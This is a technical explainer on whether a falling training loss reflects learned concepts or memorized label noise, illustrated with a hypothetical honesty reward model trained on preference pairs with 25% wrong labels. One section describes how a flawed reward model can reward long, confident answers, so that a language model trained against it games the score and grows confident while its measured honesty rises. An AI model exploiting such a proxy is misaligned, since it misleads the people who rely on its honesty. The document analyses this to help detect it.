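# Telling learned concepts from memorized noise: how to check what a falling training loss means

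## What a falling training loss can and cannot show

Training loss measures how badly a machine-learning model predicts the labels of the examples it learns from. The model is a mathematical function that takes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and uses many adjustable numbers to compute a prediction. A label is an answer, such as "cat", "spam", or "the first of these two replies is more honest", that a person or another program has attached to an input. During training, a program computes the loss on some labelled examples, shifts the adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. One full pass through the training data is an epoch, and a run can last for one epoch or hundreds.

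A falling loss shows that the model's predictions fit the recorded labels better, but not why. Trainers usually want the labels to record some property (the intended concept), such as honesty. The model may have learned this concept, or it may have memorized individual labels without learning it.

A model memorizes an example if it predicts the label correctly only because that example was in its training data. It generalizes if it predicts correctly on examples that were not. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) measure memorization by training the same model on 25 overlapping subsets of their data, with each example included in 20 runs and left out of 5. An example's memorization score is the average probability of a correct prediction in the runs that included it minus the average in the runs that did not. If those averages are 0.95 and 0.55, the score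 is 0.40.

Few teams can afford to train a model 25 times, so they usually test it on a held-out set instead. These are examples they use only for testing, never for training or for making choices about the model. A model that does well on its training data but badly on the held-out set has probably memorized training examples.

Label noise and leakage can both spoil the comparison. Label noise means labels that are wrong or arbitrary, and the noise rate is their share of all labels. Leakage occurs when the model gets information in training or testing that it would not have in real use, which makes its test score too good. *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, a practitioner's guide, mentions one such bug, an off-by-one error that gives a text model the word it should be predicting.

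### The loss for a two-way choice

Many losses exist. The common one for a choice between two labels is cross-entropy. The model outputs a probability p for one label, which leaves 1 − p for the other, and the loss on an example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that went to the recorded label. The training loss is the average over all n examples:

L = −(1/n) · Σ [ yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ) ]

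Here yᵢ is 1 if example i carries the first label and 0 if it carries the second, so only one of the two terms counts for any example. If the model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.9, the loss on that example is 0.105, and at 0.99 it is 0.010. Confident mistakes produce much larger losses. The loss is 2.303 when the recorded label gets a probability of 0.1, and 4.605 when it gets 0.01.

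A model that gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5 has a loss of −ln 0.5 = ln 2 ≈ 0.693 per example, whatever the labels are. This is the chance value for a two-way choice, and an untrained model should start close to it. *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* advises checking the starting loss against the chance value, which is −ln(1/n) for n classes, because a starting loss far from it usually means a bug.

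Loss can fall without accuracy changing, because accuracy counts only how often the model gives the recorded label more than half the probability. If that probability rises from 0.51 to 0.99 on every example, loss falls from 0.673 to 0.010 while accuracy stays at 100%.

### Four ways to get below chance

A model can lower its loss most easily by learning base rates and format, meaning how common each label is and what a valid answer looks like. If nine emails in ten are not spam, a model that ignores the email and always gives "not spam" a probability of 0.9 reaches a loss of 0.325, less than half the chance value. *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* describes loss curves that drop sharply in the first few steps for this reason alone. Something similar happens in language models. Chang and colleagues trained five copies of a small GPT-2 model in 2024, and according to *Language Model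 Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), the copies' predictions first tracked the frequency of single words, then of word pairs, and then of longer sequences.

A model can also learn a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the available data but is not the intended concept. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a small example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons always in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but it dropped to random guessing when the shapes moved to other corners, because it had learned their location rather than their appearance.

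A model can lower its training loss by memorizing individual examples instead of learning concepts. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that standard image networks have enough capacity to fit randomly assigned labels with no training errors.

And the model can learn the intended concept, which is what everyone hopes the curve means.

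One training run can contain several of these. Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, trained image generators on tiny black-and-white pictures that obeyed a hidden rule, such as that every group of three pixels contains an even number of dark ones. The generator first learned to produce clean black and white pixels. Its pictures then went from obeying the rule at chance level to obeying it almost always, and it began to reproduce training pictures only much later. With groups of nine pixels or more, the models did not learn the rule within a million steps, and any accuracy they eventually reached above chance came from memorized pictures.

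A model can also learn a general rule and memorize noise in the same training run. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small language models on 40,000 four-digit additions and gave 5% of them wrong answers. Early in training, the models produced the true sums even for the mislabeled additions, as measured by the first digit, but they later switched to the wrong answers. By the end, they reproduced the wrong answers almost perfectly and still added correctly on sums they had never seen. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* suggests that shared patterns are learned first because training reinforces them with many examples, whereas it reinforces a one-off label only when that example comes up.

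### The same curve four times

A small invented data set illustrates the difficulty. It holds 1,000 pairs of answers, each labeled to show whether the first or second answer is more honest. Its collectors were careless, so the answer marked as more honest happens to come first in 900 pairs and to be the longer one in 900. It is actually the more honest one in 900 pairs, and the other 100 labels are mistakes.

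Four models train on these pairs. Model A learns only that "first" is the common label, Model B learns only to pick the longer answer, and Model D learns only to recognise honesty. Model C learns no rule; it has stored 900 of the labels correctly and has the other 100 the wrong way round. Suppose each model backs its choice with a confidence c that climbs steadily from 0.5 to 0.9. Each then gives probability c to the recorded label in 900 pairs and 1 − c in the other 100, so all four have the same loss at every moment:

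L(c) = −0.9 ln c − 0.1 ln(1 − c)

As c rises through 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the training loss falls through 0.693, 0.551, 0.441, 0.362 and 0.325. This smooth, healthy-looking curve is identical for all four models. Their training accuracy also ends at the same 90%, so the models differ only in their results on new pairs.

| What the model learned | Final training loss | Accuracy on new pairs, collected just as carelessly | Accuracy on new pairs with order and length randomized and labels corrected |
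|---|---|---|---|
| A: base rates | 0.325 | 90% | 50% |
| B: a shortcut (length) | 0.325 | 90% | 50% |
| C: individual examples | 0.325 | 50% | 50% |
| D: the intended concept | 0.325 | 90% | 100% |

The example is contrived, in that real models rarely improve in step like this, and the details of a real curve carry some information. But the pattern in the middle column of accuracies does not depend on that. An ordinary held-out set reveals memorization but not reliance on the shortcut, because the shortcut works as well there as in training.

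Experiments with real models support this. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small models to judge strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data equally well: "equal numbers of opening and closing brackets" and "every bracket properly nested". All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings. The researchers then ran a conflict test, which uses cases where two candidate rules give opposite answers. Their test strings had equal numbers of each bracket in an impossible order, such as `)(`. Some models counted brackets, others checked nesting, and a few went by the first symbol in the string.

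The data cannot show which of those models learned the intended concept. That depends on which rule the trainers wanted, and nothing in the training set distinguishes the two rules.

The problem also occurs outside toy data designed to be ambiguous. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained the language model BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence implies another, changing only the order of the examples and the random starting values of the last layer. The 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the usual test. On one set of conflict cases, where the correct answer is, for example, that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", they scored between 0% and 66%.

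### A reward model for honesty

The rest of this report uses one hypothetical case to examine what a model has learned from its training data. A company wants its language model to answer honestly, so it collects 10,000 preference pairs, each with two answers to one prompt and a label marking the answer a judge thought more honest. It trains a reward model on these pairs to score answers, and will use those scores to train the language model. A quarter of the labels (2,500) are wrong. After several epochs, the reward model scores the labelled winner higher in 98% of the training pairs.

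Base rates cannot explain the result, because the reward model scores each answer separately and so cannot use a tendency to list the winner first. A perfect judge of honesty would agree with the 7,500 correct labels and disagree with the rest, for a training accuracy of 75%. This model's 98% accuracy cannot come from judging honesty alone, because it agrees with 9,800 labels and must therefore match at least 2,300 of the wrong ones.

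What made up the rest depends on the kind of mistakes the judges made. If their mistakes were random, the model can match them only by memorizing them. If they tended to mistake long or confident answers for honest ones, a shortcut could reproduce many of their mistakes, and would keep doing so on held-out pairs that the same judges had labelled. How the model matched the 7,500 correct labels is just as unclear. It may judge honesty well and have memorized some exceptions, like the adding models that Du and colleagues trained, or it may have learned nothing about honesty and memorized every label.

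The numbers in this case are invented but plausible. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran error-detection software on five public preference data sets, and it flagged 1.4% to 47.8% of the labels as probably wrong, depending on the data set. These flags are estimates, and some flagged labels may be sincere minority opinions. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a report on building reward models, includes a more direct check, in which people who relabelled pairs agreed with the original human labels 76% to 81% of the time. The same report describes reward models that learned features such as text format when the data mixed pairs with opposite preferences.

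Memorization is also well documented in reward models. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model, says that the company's reward models memorized so heavily that performance collapsed on a second epoch. Verhoeven and colleagues saw a milder version, in which training loss dropped sharply after each epoch but accuracy on unseen pairs was lower after three epochs than after one (63% versus 65% on one data set, 69% versus 72% on the other).

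### Why a mistake about values costs more

A model's learned values are the standards it actually acquired from training, which show in how it scores answers or acts. "The reward model has learned to value honesty" is a claim about those values, and it is much stronger than "the reward model fits 98% of its labels," which is only about the training data.

Overrating a model on an ordinary task usually does limited damage. If a parcel sorter scores 98% in training and 80% in the warehouse, parcels go to the wrong towns and someone notices within the week. A reward model's errors do more damage because its scores are used to train a second model. Pan and colleagues argue that this second round of training amplifies the errors instead of averaging them out, since the model being trained improves its score fastest wherever the scoring is mistaken. If the honesty scorer has actually learned to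 give high scores to long, confident answers, the company's language model will become long-winded and confident while its measured honesty keeps rising.

A low held-out loss does little to rule this out. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports on several small reward models whose held-out losses differed slightly. The model with the worst loss remained reliable when the researchers optimized against it, while some with better losses did not.

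People also rely most on a model's honesty when they cannot check its answers themselves, so they are least likely to complain about the failures that matter. And a team that believes its model is honest has a reason to check it less.

This argument rests on how the errors spread, not on measurements of the harm they do, and it has exceptions. Mistakes on ordinary tasks can be fatal. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that had largely learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. Its performance fell visibly on scans from new hospitals, where doctors had diagnoses to compare it with. To check a model's honesty, however, the company may have only more labels from the same judges, who got a quarter of the original labels wrong.

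## Experiments with random labels

If the judges' mistakes in the honesty data were random, the reward model must have memorized at least 2,300 wrong labels individually. In 2016, Zhang and colleagues showed that networks can do this on a large scale. They trained ordinary image networks on random labels, and the training error went to zero. This was surprising because random labels have no pattern to learn, so the loss would be expected to stop falling.

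They worked mainly with CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. They replaced every training label with a randomly chosen class, kept those labels fixed throughout training, and used the same training settings as for the true labels. The networks were a small version of Inception, an older design called AlexNet, and two multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are simpler networks with no built-in treatment of image layout. Random guessing would classify about 10% of the test images correctly.

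| Network | Parameters | True labels: training / test accuracy | Random labels: training / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% / 85.75% | 100% / 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% / 52.39% | 100% / 10.48% |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100% / 50.51% | 99.34% / 10.61% |

With random labels, the loss took longer to start falling but then fell quickly, and training took only a small multiple of the usual time. The result was similar on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. With no tuning for the task, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% accuracy on the randomly labeled training images and 0.11% on test images, where chance is 0.1%.

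The team then altered the images instead of the labels. They scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way, then scrambled each image differently, and then replaced the images with random noise. The networks still fitted the training set. They even started to fit noise images sooner than real images with random labels, perhaps because noise images differ more from one another than two photographs of cats do, which makes it easier to learn a separate label for each.

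### What regularizers change

One could object that the runs in the table used no explicit regularizers, which are additions to training meant to discourage memorization. For example, weight decay penalizes large weights, dropout switches off random parts of the network at each step, and data augmentation replaces each image with altered copies, such as cropped or flipped ones.

With true labels, regularizers improve test accuracy, but the networks reach most of that accuracy without them. Random cropping and weight decay together raised the small Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%. The effect was larger on ImageNet, where accuracy rose from 59.80% with no regularizers to 72.95% with augmentation alone and 77.84% with augmentation, dropout and weight decay. With random labels, the regularizers mostly failed to prevent memorization. The ImageNet network still fitted 91.18% of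 its random labels with dropout and weight decay. The small Inception fitted over 99% of random CIFAR-10 labels with augmentation, although this took longer training and one changed setting.

AlexNet was the exception. With its default weight decay, it failed to converge on random CIFAR-10 labels but fitted the true labels perfectly and scored 77.36% on the test images. For that combination of network and settings, a training loss near zero would have been evidence of a pattern in the labels. That conclusion depends on having also trained the network on random labels, which is the idea behind the shuffled-label test.

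### A small network that fits any labels

Zhang and colleagues also proved that memorizing needs surprisingly few weights. Take n distinct points z₁, …, zₙ, each a list of d numbers, and any n target values y₁, …, yₙ. A network with 2n + d weights can output exactly the right target at every point. It uses rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise:

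c(z) = Σⱼ wⱼ · max(⟨a, z⟩ − bⱼ, 0), for j from 1 to n

Here ⟨a, z⟩ is the sum of the numbers in z, each multiplied by its matching weight in a. The list a holds d weights, b holds n thresholds, and w holds n output weights, for a total of 2n + d parameters. The proof constructs these parameters in four steps.

1. Choose a so that the numbers xᵢ = ⟨a, zᵢ⟩ all differ. Almost any random choice works when the points are distinct. Renumber the points so that x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ.
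2. Place one threshold just before each point: b₁ < x₁ < b₂ < x₂ < … < bₙ < xₙ. Unit j is now off for every point before point j and on from there onwards.
3. Collect the unit outputs in a table A, with Aᵢⱼ = max(xᵢ − bⱼ, 0). Every entry above the diagonal is zero, because those units are still off, and every diagonal entry is positive. A table of this shape is always invertible.
4. Solve Aw = y for the output weights. Invertibility guarantees exactly one solution for any y whatever.

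Suppose three points land at 1, 2 and 3, the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the targets are 1, 0 and 1. Fitting the first point requires 0.5w₁ = 1, so w₁ = 2. Fitting the second requires 1.5 × 2 + 0.5w₂ = 0, so w₂ = −6. Fitting the third requires 2.5 × 2 − 1.5 × 6 + 0.5w₃ = 1, so w₃ = 10. If the third target changes to 0, only w₃ changes, to 8. Each new unit fits one more example without changing the outputs for the earlier ones.

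The proof uses the labels only in its fourth step, so it holds even if they make no sense. The CIFAR-10 networks took in 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, or 2,352 numbers, so 102,352 weights would be enough to fit any two-way labelling of all 50,000 images. The small Inception has 16 times as many. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, and the evidence that ordinary training finds such weights comes from experiments.

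### Why the older guarantees became empty

Classical learning theory tried to guarantee good results on new data by limiting how flexible a model could be. One measure of flexibility is Rademacher complexity. Write H for the set of all functions that a network can compute with some setting of its weights, and let each function h answer +1 or −1. Flip a fair coin σᵢ, also worth +1 or −1, for each of the n inputs, and see how well the best function in H matches the coins:

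R(H) = average over coin flips of [ max over h in H of (1/n) · Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

R(H) is 0 when H contains a single function, because a fixed list of answers matches random coin flips half the time on average. It is 1 when the functions in H can match every possible sequence of flips. By a standard theorem, the error rate on new examples is, with high probability, at most the training error plus R(H) plus a term that shrinks as n grows.

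R(H) measures how well the networks can fit coin flips, which is almost exactly what the random-label experiment tested. The networks fit the random labels, so R(H) must be close to 1, and the theorem guarantees only that the error rate will not exceed about 100%. The bound also cannot distinguish the Inception run that scored 85.75% from the one that scored 9.78%, because R(H) depends on the inputs and the network but not on the real labels.

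*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) argues that excluding functions training would never reach does not make H small enough, because training did reach the functions that fit random labels. The paper adds a simpler argument about noise. If even the best possible model disagrees with a share q of new labels, a model with zero training error has a gap of at least q between its error on training data and its error on new data, however much data it was trained on. For example, a reward model that perfectly fitted honesty labels with a random 25% error rate would disagree with at least a quarter of new labels from the same judges.

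Some newer bounds use properties of the particular trained model and give informative values. But Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the informative bounds they examined depend on a prior assumption that the models that fit the data can be greatly compressed.

### What networks learn from random labels

A network trained on random labels can still learn about the images, even though the labels are unrelated to them. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained a network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then continued training it on 25,000 other images. In one set-up, the first round of training made the second faster, whether the second used real labels or new random ones. The advantage remained after they rescaled the weights to their original size, so a change in the size of the weights could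 not fully explain it.

They traced part of the benefit to the first layer, whose weights had lined up with the principal components of the images, the directions in which small patches of pixels vary most. They proved that this alignment must happen on average, whatever the labels, if the inputs have a bell-shaped distribution. With a different starting scale and a different number of random classes, however, the later layers became so specialized that the second round of training was slower. In both set-ups, final accuracy on real labels was lower than without the first round.

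Data augmentation has a much stronger effect. In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) trained networks to fit random labels perfectly while altering each image at every step. They found that only the last layers memorized the labels. After discarding these layers, they classified each test image by the true labels of the 20 training images with the most similar features in the layers below. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 76.2%, compared with 12.4% after training on random labels without augmentation and 40.6% for an untrained network.

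They attribute this to the network's limited capacity. Augmentation creates so many versions of each image that the network cannot store them separately, so it has to learn that cropped and flipped copies of a cat photo are the same picture. In a control experiment that supports this explanation, they replaced the altered copies with different photographs of the same true class, all carrying one random label, and the useful features disappeared. The augmentation, rather than the labels, had taught the network which changes to a picture do not matter. Someone who found good features inside the honesty scorer could similarly mistake them for a result of the honesty labels, because a language model has many useful features before it is trained on those labels.

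### How many labels a language model can hold

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) applied the random-data method to language models to measure how much they store. (The version presented at the ICML conference in 2026 has "can" in place of "do" in its title.) They generated sequences of 64 tokens, the word-like units that a language model processes, and drew each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704. No token helps to predict any other, so a model can encode a sequence in fewer than 704 bits only by storing information about that sequence.

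A trained model that gives a sequence the probability p can encode it in −log₂ p bits. If a 704-bit sequence takes only 100 bits to encode this way, the model has stored the other 604. The researchers added up the stored bits over the whole data set and repeated the experiment with larger data sets until the total stopped growing. For models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, the total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

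Each honesty label is a choice between two answers, so it carries at most one bit, and all 10,000 labels carry at most 10,000 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, they would fit into about 2,800 parameters, or one in every 2.9 million in a reward model with 8 billion parameters.

The rate of 3.6 bits per parameter varies between models. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter for a family of small transformers, which would raise the requirement to nearly 13,000 parameters. The estimate is even rougher for fine-tuning, in which trainers adapt an existing model. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights that trainers adjust while the original model stays frozen. On a small model, these stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. On a larger one, adapters of about 400,000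 parameters stored 2.27 bits per parameter in one type of layer and 0.53 in another.

How much a model memorizes also depends on how long it trains. Morris and colleagues trained each model for a million steps, but a reward model that processes 64 preference pairs per step gets through the honesty data in 157. Even after several epochs, it may have used only a small fraction of its capacity. Both storage measurements also used random text, whereas the reward model has to recognise long, meaningful answers and attach a label to each pair.

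The honesty scorer still seems to have had enough capacity to memorize its labels. Tan and colleagues added an adapter of about 550,000 parameters to a half-billion-parameter model, and it stored about 1.2 million bits, 120 times the number needed for the honesty labels.

### From "it could" to "it did"

A model may have room to memorize all its labels without doing so. In the table of CIFAR-10 results, the small Inception had room for 50,000 arbitrary labels, but when trained on the true labels it classified 85.75% of new images correctly, which it could not have done by only storing the training answers.

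The Inception trained on true labels still memorized some of its training examples. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) uses the same kind of memorization score as the 25-run experiment on reward models. Averaged over training examples, this score equals the expected gap between training and test accuracy. All of the networks here have 100% training accuracy. With true labels, the gap is about 14 percentage points for the Inception and 48 for the three-layer perceptron. With random labels, it is 90 for both.

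Zhang and colleagues also tested cases between true and fully random labels by giving each CIFAR-10 label a probability p of being replaced by a random class. At p = 0.5, about 55% of the labels are still correct, since a random draw sometimes hits the true class. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every noise level, but their test error rose steadily towards 90% as p increased. They had learned whatever pattern remained and memorized the rest. The small language models that Du and colleagues trained on partly wrong sums did the same, and *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports another case with noisy arithmetic.

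In fine-tuning, an adapter can memorize far less than its capacity allows. Tan and colleagues trained an adapter with 2.2 million parameters on 2,000 addition problems, most of which the original model could already solve. At two bits per parameter, it had room for over 4 million bits, but it stored only about 193 bits specific to its training examples, or a tenth of a bit per problem. The same kind of adapter memorized much more when they planted random eight-digit codes, which no rule could predict, in a different task. It stored 23.8 of the 26.4 bits in each code that appeared 16 times.

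Morris and colleagues trained language models from scratch on real text and found that they began to generalize only once the data set held more information than the models could store. If reward models followed the same pattern, a huge one trained on 10,000 labels should memorize them. The comparison is loose, because a reward model is already pretrained on language, which may make the concept easy to learn. Capacity makes memorization possible but does not determine whether it happens, so finding out how much a model memorized requires testing it on examples it was not trained on.

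### Rare cases that a good learner must memorize

Memorization sounds like a defect. Feldman argues that for many kinds of data, the most accurate learner has to do it.

The argument starts from the observation that most classes are mixtures of many subgroups, a few common and most rare. A data set of bird photographs might have hundreds of sparrows on a branch and a single nightjar on the ground at dusk. If nothing else in the data predicts that nightjar's label, the learner can get it right only by memorizing it. If such pictures make up about 1/n of the population, where n is the number of training examples, the learner will probably encounter more of them, and the memorized label will help. If they are far rarer, the label is useless. One example isn't enough to show which case applies, so the learner does best to memorize all such examples.

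The accuracy a learner loses by not fitting rare examples depends on the length of the tail of rare subgroups. Feldman works through a case with 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subgroups whose frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subgroup. A learner that fails to fit them is about 7 percentage points less accurate than the best possible learner, which has an error rate of about 15%.

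The same reasoning applies to wrong labels, but only in some cases. Suppose the honesty data include a single pair about maritime insurance. Its label has a 75% chance of being correct and is the only clue available, so memorizing it is worthwhile even though it may be wrong. If 400 pairs contrast an overconfident medical answer with a cautious one, the majority shows which labels are mistakes, and memorizing the exceptions doesn't help and may do harm.

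Feldman supports the theory with results from differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can affect a model and so prevents it from memorizing individual labels. In one comparison, a model reached 82.7% accuracy on photographs of house numbers with private training and 92.8% with normal training. Private training also adds random noise, so the loss of memorization may not explain the whole difference. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), lists further support from image and language tasks. It also warns that memorizing can hurt when the noise rate is high, and that it is unclear how far the theory applies to more typical data. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory, arguing that a model can combine memorized rare items to answer correctly in cases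 it has never seen.

A quarter of the honesty labels are wrong. Memorizing the rare pairs might still help the reward model, but that does little to justify memorizing wrong labels on the common ones.

### When a perfect fit does no harm

When a model fits noisy labels perfectly and still predicts well, researchers call this benign interpolation or benign overfitting. In 2026 they were still debating when and why it happens.

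*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) explains how a model can fit wrong labels and still predict well on new points, by separating what the model stores from what affects its predictions elsewhere. One example compares five learning methods on 4,096 training points with 15% of the labels wrong. All five fit about 99.9% of the training labels. The best achievable error rate on new points is 15%, and the methods exceed it by 0.1 to 13.1 percentage points.

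Of the models that fit every training label, the best keeps a look-up table of those labels, mistakes included, and uses it only when exactly the same input comes up again. For any other input, it takes a majority vote among similar training examples, which a few wrong labels barely affect. In the worst, a decision tree grown to full depth, each wrong label also spoils predictions for similar inputs. Nikolaou proves that all models that fit the training labels perfectly store the same amount of label noise, so that amount cannot distinguish the best from the worst. For 10,000 honesty labels with a random 25% error rate, it is about 8,100 bits, whether or not the model has also learned to recognise honesty.

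In Nikolaou's account, learned concepts differ from memorized noise in how much a prediction changes when the model trains on a different sample of the data. Measuring this change requires no new labels, which helps when labels are scarce. But Nikolaou acknowledges that the measure can fail when label errors favour one side. If the honesty judges consistently preferred long answers, the model would learn the same shortcut from every sample of their labels, and its wrong predictions would be stable.

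It is less certain how often real networks resemble the look-up table with a majority vote. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) describes a network trained on 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels, plus 1,400 cars with random ones. It concludes the opposite of earlier analyses of shallow networks, in which fitting the noisy labels eventually made predictions worse. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026), however, objects that almost all work on benign overfitting in neural networks assumes far more input dimensions than data points. It instead studies data of fixed dimension, which it considers often more realistic.

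The usual explanation for why a model can fit its training data perfectly and still predict well is incomplete. Many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, and the common view is that training tends to pick a simple one, which then predicts well. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that there is no proof that a simple model will predict well. They know of no theorem for this comparable to those of classical theory, which linked good predictions to a limited set of possible models. The new accounts rely instead on the simplicity of a single model, measured for instance by small weights or a short description.

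Zhang and colleagues showed that small weights are a poor guide to test error. They fitted handwritten digits perfectly with a linear method that picks the solution with the smallest weights. When they processed the images first, the size of that solution rose from about 220 to 390, but the test error halved from 1.2% to 0.6%.

Description length is also a problematic measure, because it depends on the language of the description. Even if training favours rules that are simple in some ordinary sense, that gives little reason to trust the honesty scorer, because "pick the longer answer" is a much simpler rule than "pick the more honest one".

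## Reading training curves for signs of memorization

The four models with identical curves all ended at a training loss of 0.325 on data where 10% of the labels were wrong. That value is the noise floor for those data, the lowest average loss a model can reach without memorizing any of the wrong labels. You can infer little about what a model has learned from a curve that stays above the floor, but a curve that sinks well below it usually indicates memorization.

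### The noise floor

Suppose that a share e of the labels is wrong, at random, and that a model has learned the concept perfectly but cannot tell which labels are the wrong ones. If it gives the truly more honest answer a probability q in every pair, the recorded label gets q when it is correct and 1 − q when it is wrong. The average loss is

L(q) = −(1 − e) ln q − e ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve, −(1 − e)/q + e/(1 − q), is zero at q = 1 − e. The model therefore does best when it is exactly as confident as the labels are reliable, and its loss is then

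H(e) = −e ln e − (1 − e) ln(1 − e)

For the 10,000 honesty labels, e = 0.25 and the floor is 0.562. The floor would be 0.199 with 5% wrong labels, and at 50% it reaches the chance value of 0.693, because the labels then carry no information. Even a scorer that judged honesty perfectly would increase its loss by giving its choices a probability above 0.75. If it used 0.99 every time, its training loss would be 1.159, much worse than guessing. A training loss near zero on noisy labels therefore suggests that the scorer has memorized the wrong labels.

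The loss can also fall below H(e) without memorization if some pairs are mislabeled more often than others. Suppose the judges label 5,000 easy pairs correctly and guess on 5,000 hard ones, so a quarter of all labels are still wrong. A model that can tell which pairs are hard can assign probability 1 to the correct label on the easy pairs and 0.5 to each label on the hard ones, for an average loss of 0.347.

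Accuracy is a safer guide, because that model still matches only 75% of the labels. To match a larger share A, a model has to match wrong labels too. Even if it matches every correct label, the share M of wrong labels it matches must be at least

M ≥ (A − (1 − e)) / e

The honesty scorer's training accuracy is 98%, so M is at least (0.98 − 0.75)/0.25 = 92%, which is the 2,300 wrong labels counted earlier. If the mistakes are random, a less accurate scorer would have to memorize more labels. One that was right about honesty 80% of the time would match only 65% of the recorded labels without memorizing any, so it would have to memorize at least 3,300 to reach 98%.

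The formula gave a correct lower bound in an experiment where the wrong labels were known. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) trained small networks on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, after changing 20% of the labels to a random wrong digit. Final training accuracy was 99.2%, so by the formula the networks had fitted at least 96% of the wrong labels. The measured share was 97.9%.

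### Estimating the noise rate

Teams rarely know e, but they can estimate it by having two annotators label the same pairs independently. If each errs at rate e, they disagree whenever exactly one of them errs, so the disagreement rate is d = 2e(1 − e). Solving for the error rate gives

e = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2

Disagreement on 37.5% of pairs implies an error rate of 25%. The people who relabelled pairs for the Skywork-Reward-V2 report disagreed with the original labels on 19% to 24% of them. If both groups were equally reliable, the error rate would be 11% to 14%.

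A rough estimate of e is enough. With 400 doubly labelled pairs and 37.5% disagreement, e could be anywhere from about 21% to 30% because of sampling error. Anywhere in that range, 98% training accuracy means the scorer matched at least 90% of the wrong labels.

Shared mistakes are a more serious problem. If 2,000 of the 10,000 honesty pairs contain a long, confident, false answer that fools every judge, and each judge errs at random on 6.25% of the others, a quarter of the labels are wrong, as before. But two judges now disagree on only 9.4% of pairs, so the formula gives an error rate of 5%. That is close to the share of random mistakes (500 in 10,000), which is the relevant number for the noise floor, but it leaves out the 2,000 shared mistakes, which a model can learn as a shortcut. A scorer with 98% training accuracy might then have memorized only about 300 labels and learned to reward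 confident falsehoods.

The formula also goes wrong when the annotators differ in skill or the pairs differ in difficulty. Annotators with error rates of 10% and 40% disagree on 42% of pairs, and the formula gives 30% for both. Adding a third annotator gives three disagreement rates, which are enough to work out each annotator's error rate, but only if their errors are independent. If two annotators label 5,000 easy pairs without error and guess on 5,000 hard ones, they disagree on 25% of all pairs, and the formula gives an error rate of about 15% instead of the true 25%.

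### Stair steps in fine-tuning curves

Some signs of memorization are visible without an estimate of the noise rate. In *Can LLMs learn from a single example?*, Howard and Whitaker (2023) describe one they saw while fine-tuning a language model on multiple-choice science questions. The training loss barely moved during the second and third epochs but dropped abruptly at the start of each, first from 0.8 to 0.5 and then from 0.5 to under 0.2. They suspected a bug until other practitioners reported the same pattern with different training code, and with full fine-tuning as well as LoRA adapters.

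The steps make sense if the model memorizes questions after seeing them once. A training program normally computes the loss on a batch just before it adjusts the model on it. During the first epoch every question is new, so the training loss behaves like a held-out loss. When the second epoch begins, the model has seen every question once.

Howard and Whitaker tested whether a model was memorizing its training questions by varying the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. In each of two epochs, the rate rose over the first tenth of the data and then gradually fell, and the questions came in the same order. If the model was memorizing, it should have retained the questions it saw at a high rate but not those it saw at a low rate. In the second epoch, as predicted, loss stayed high at first, fell sharply at the questions the model had first seen at a high rate, and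 rose again towards the end.

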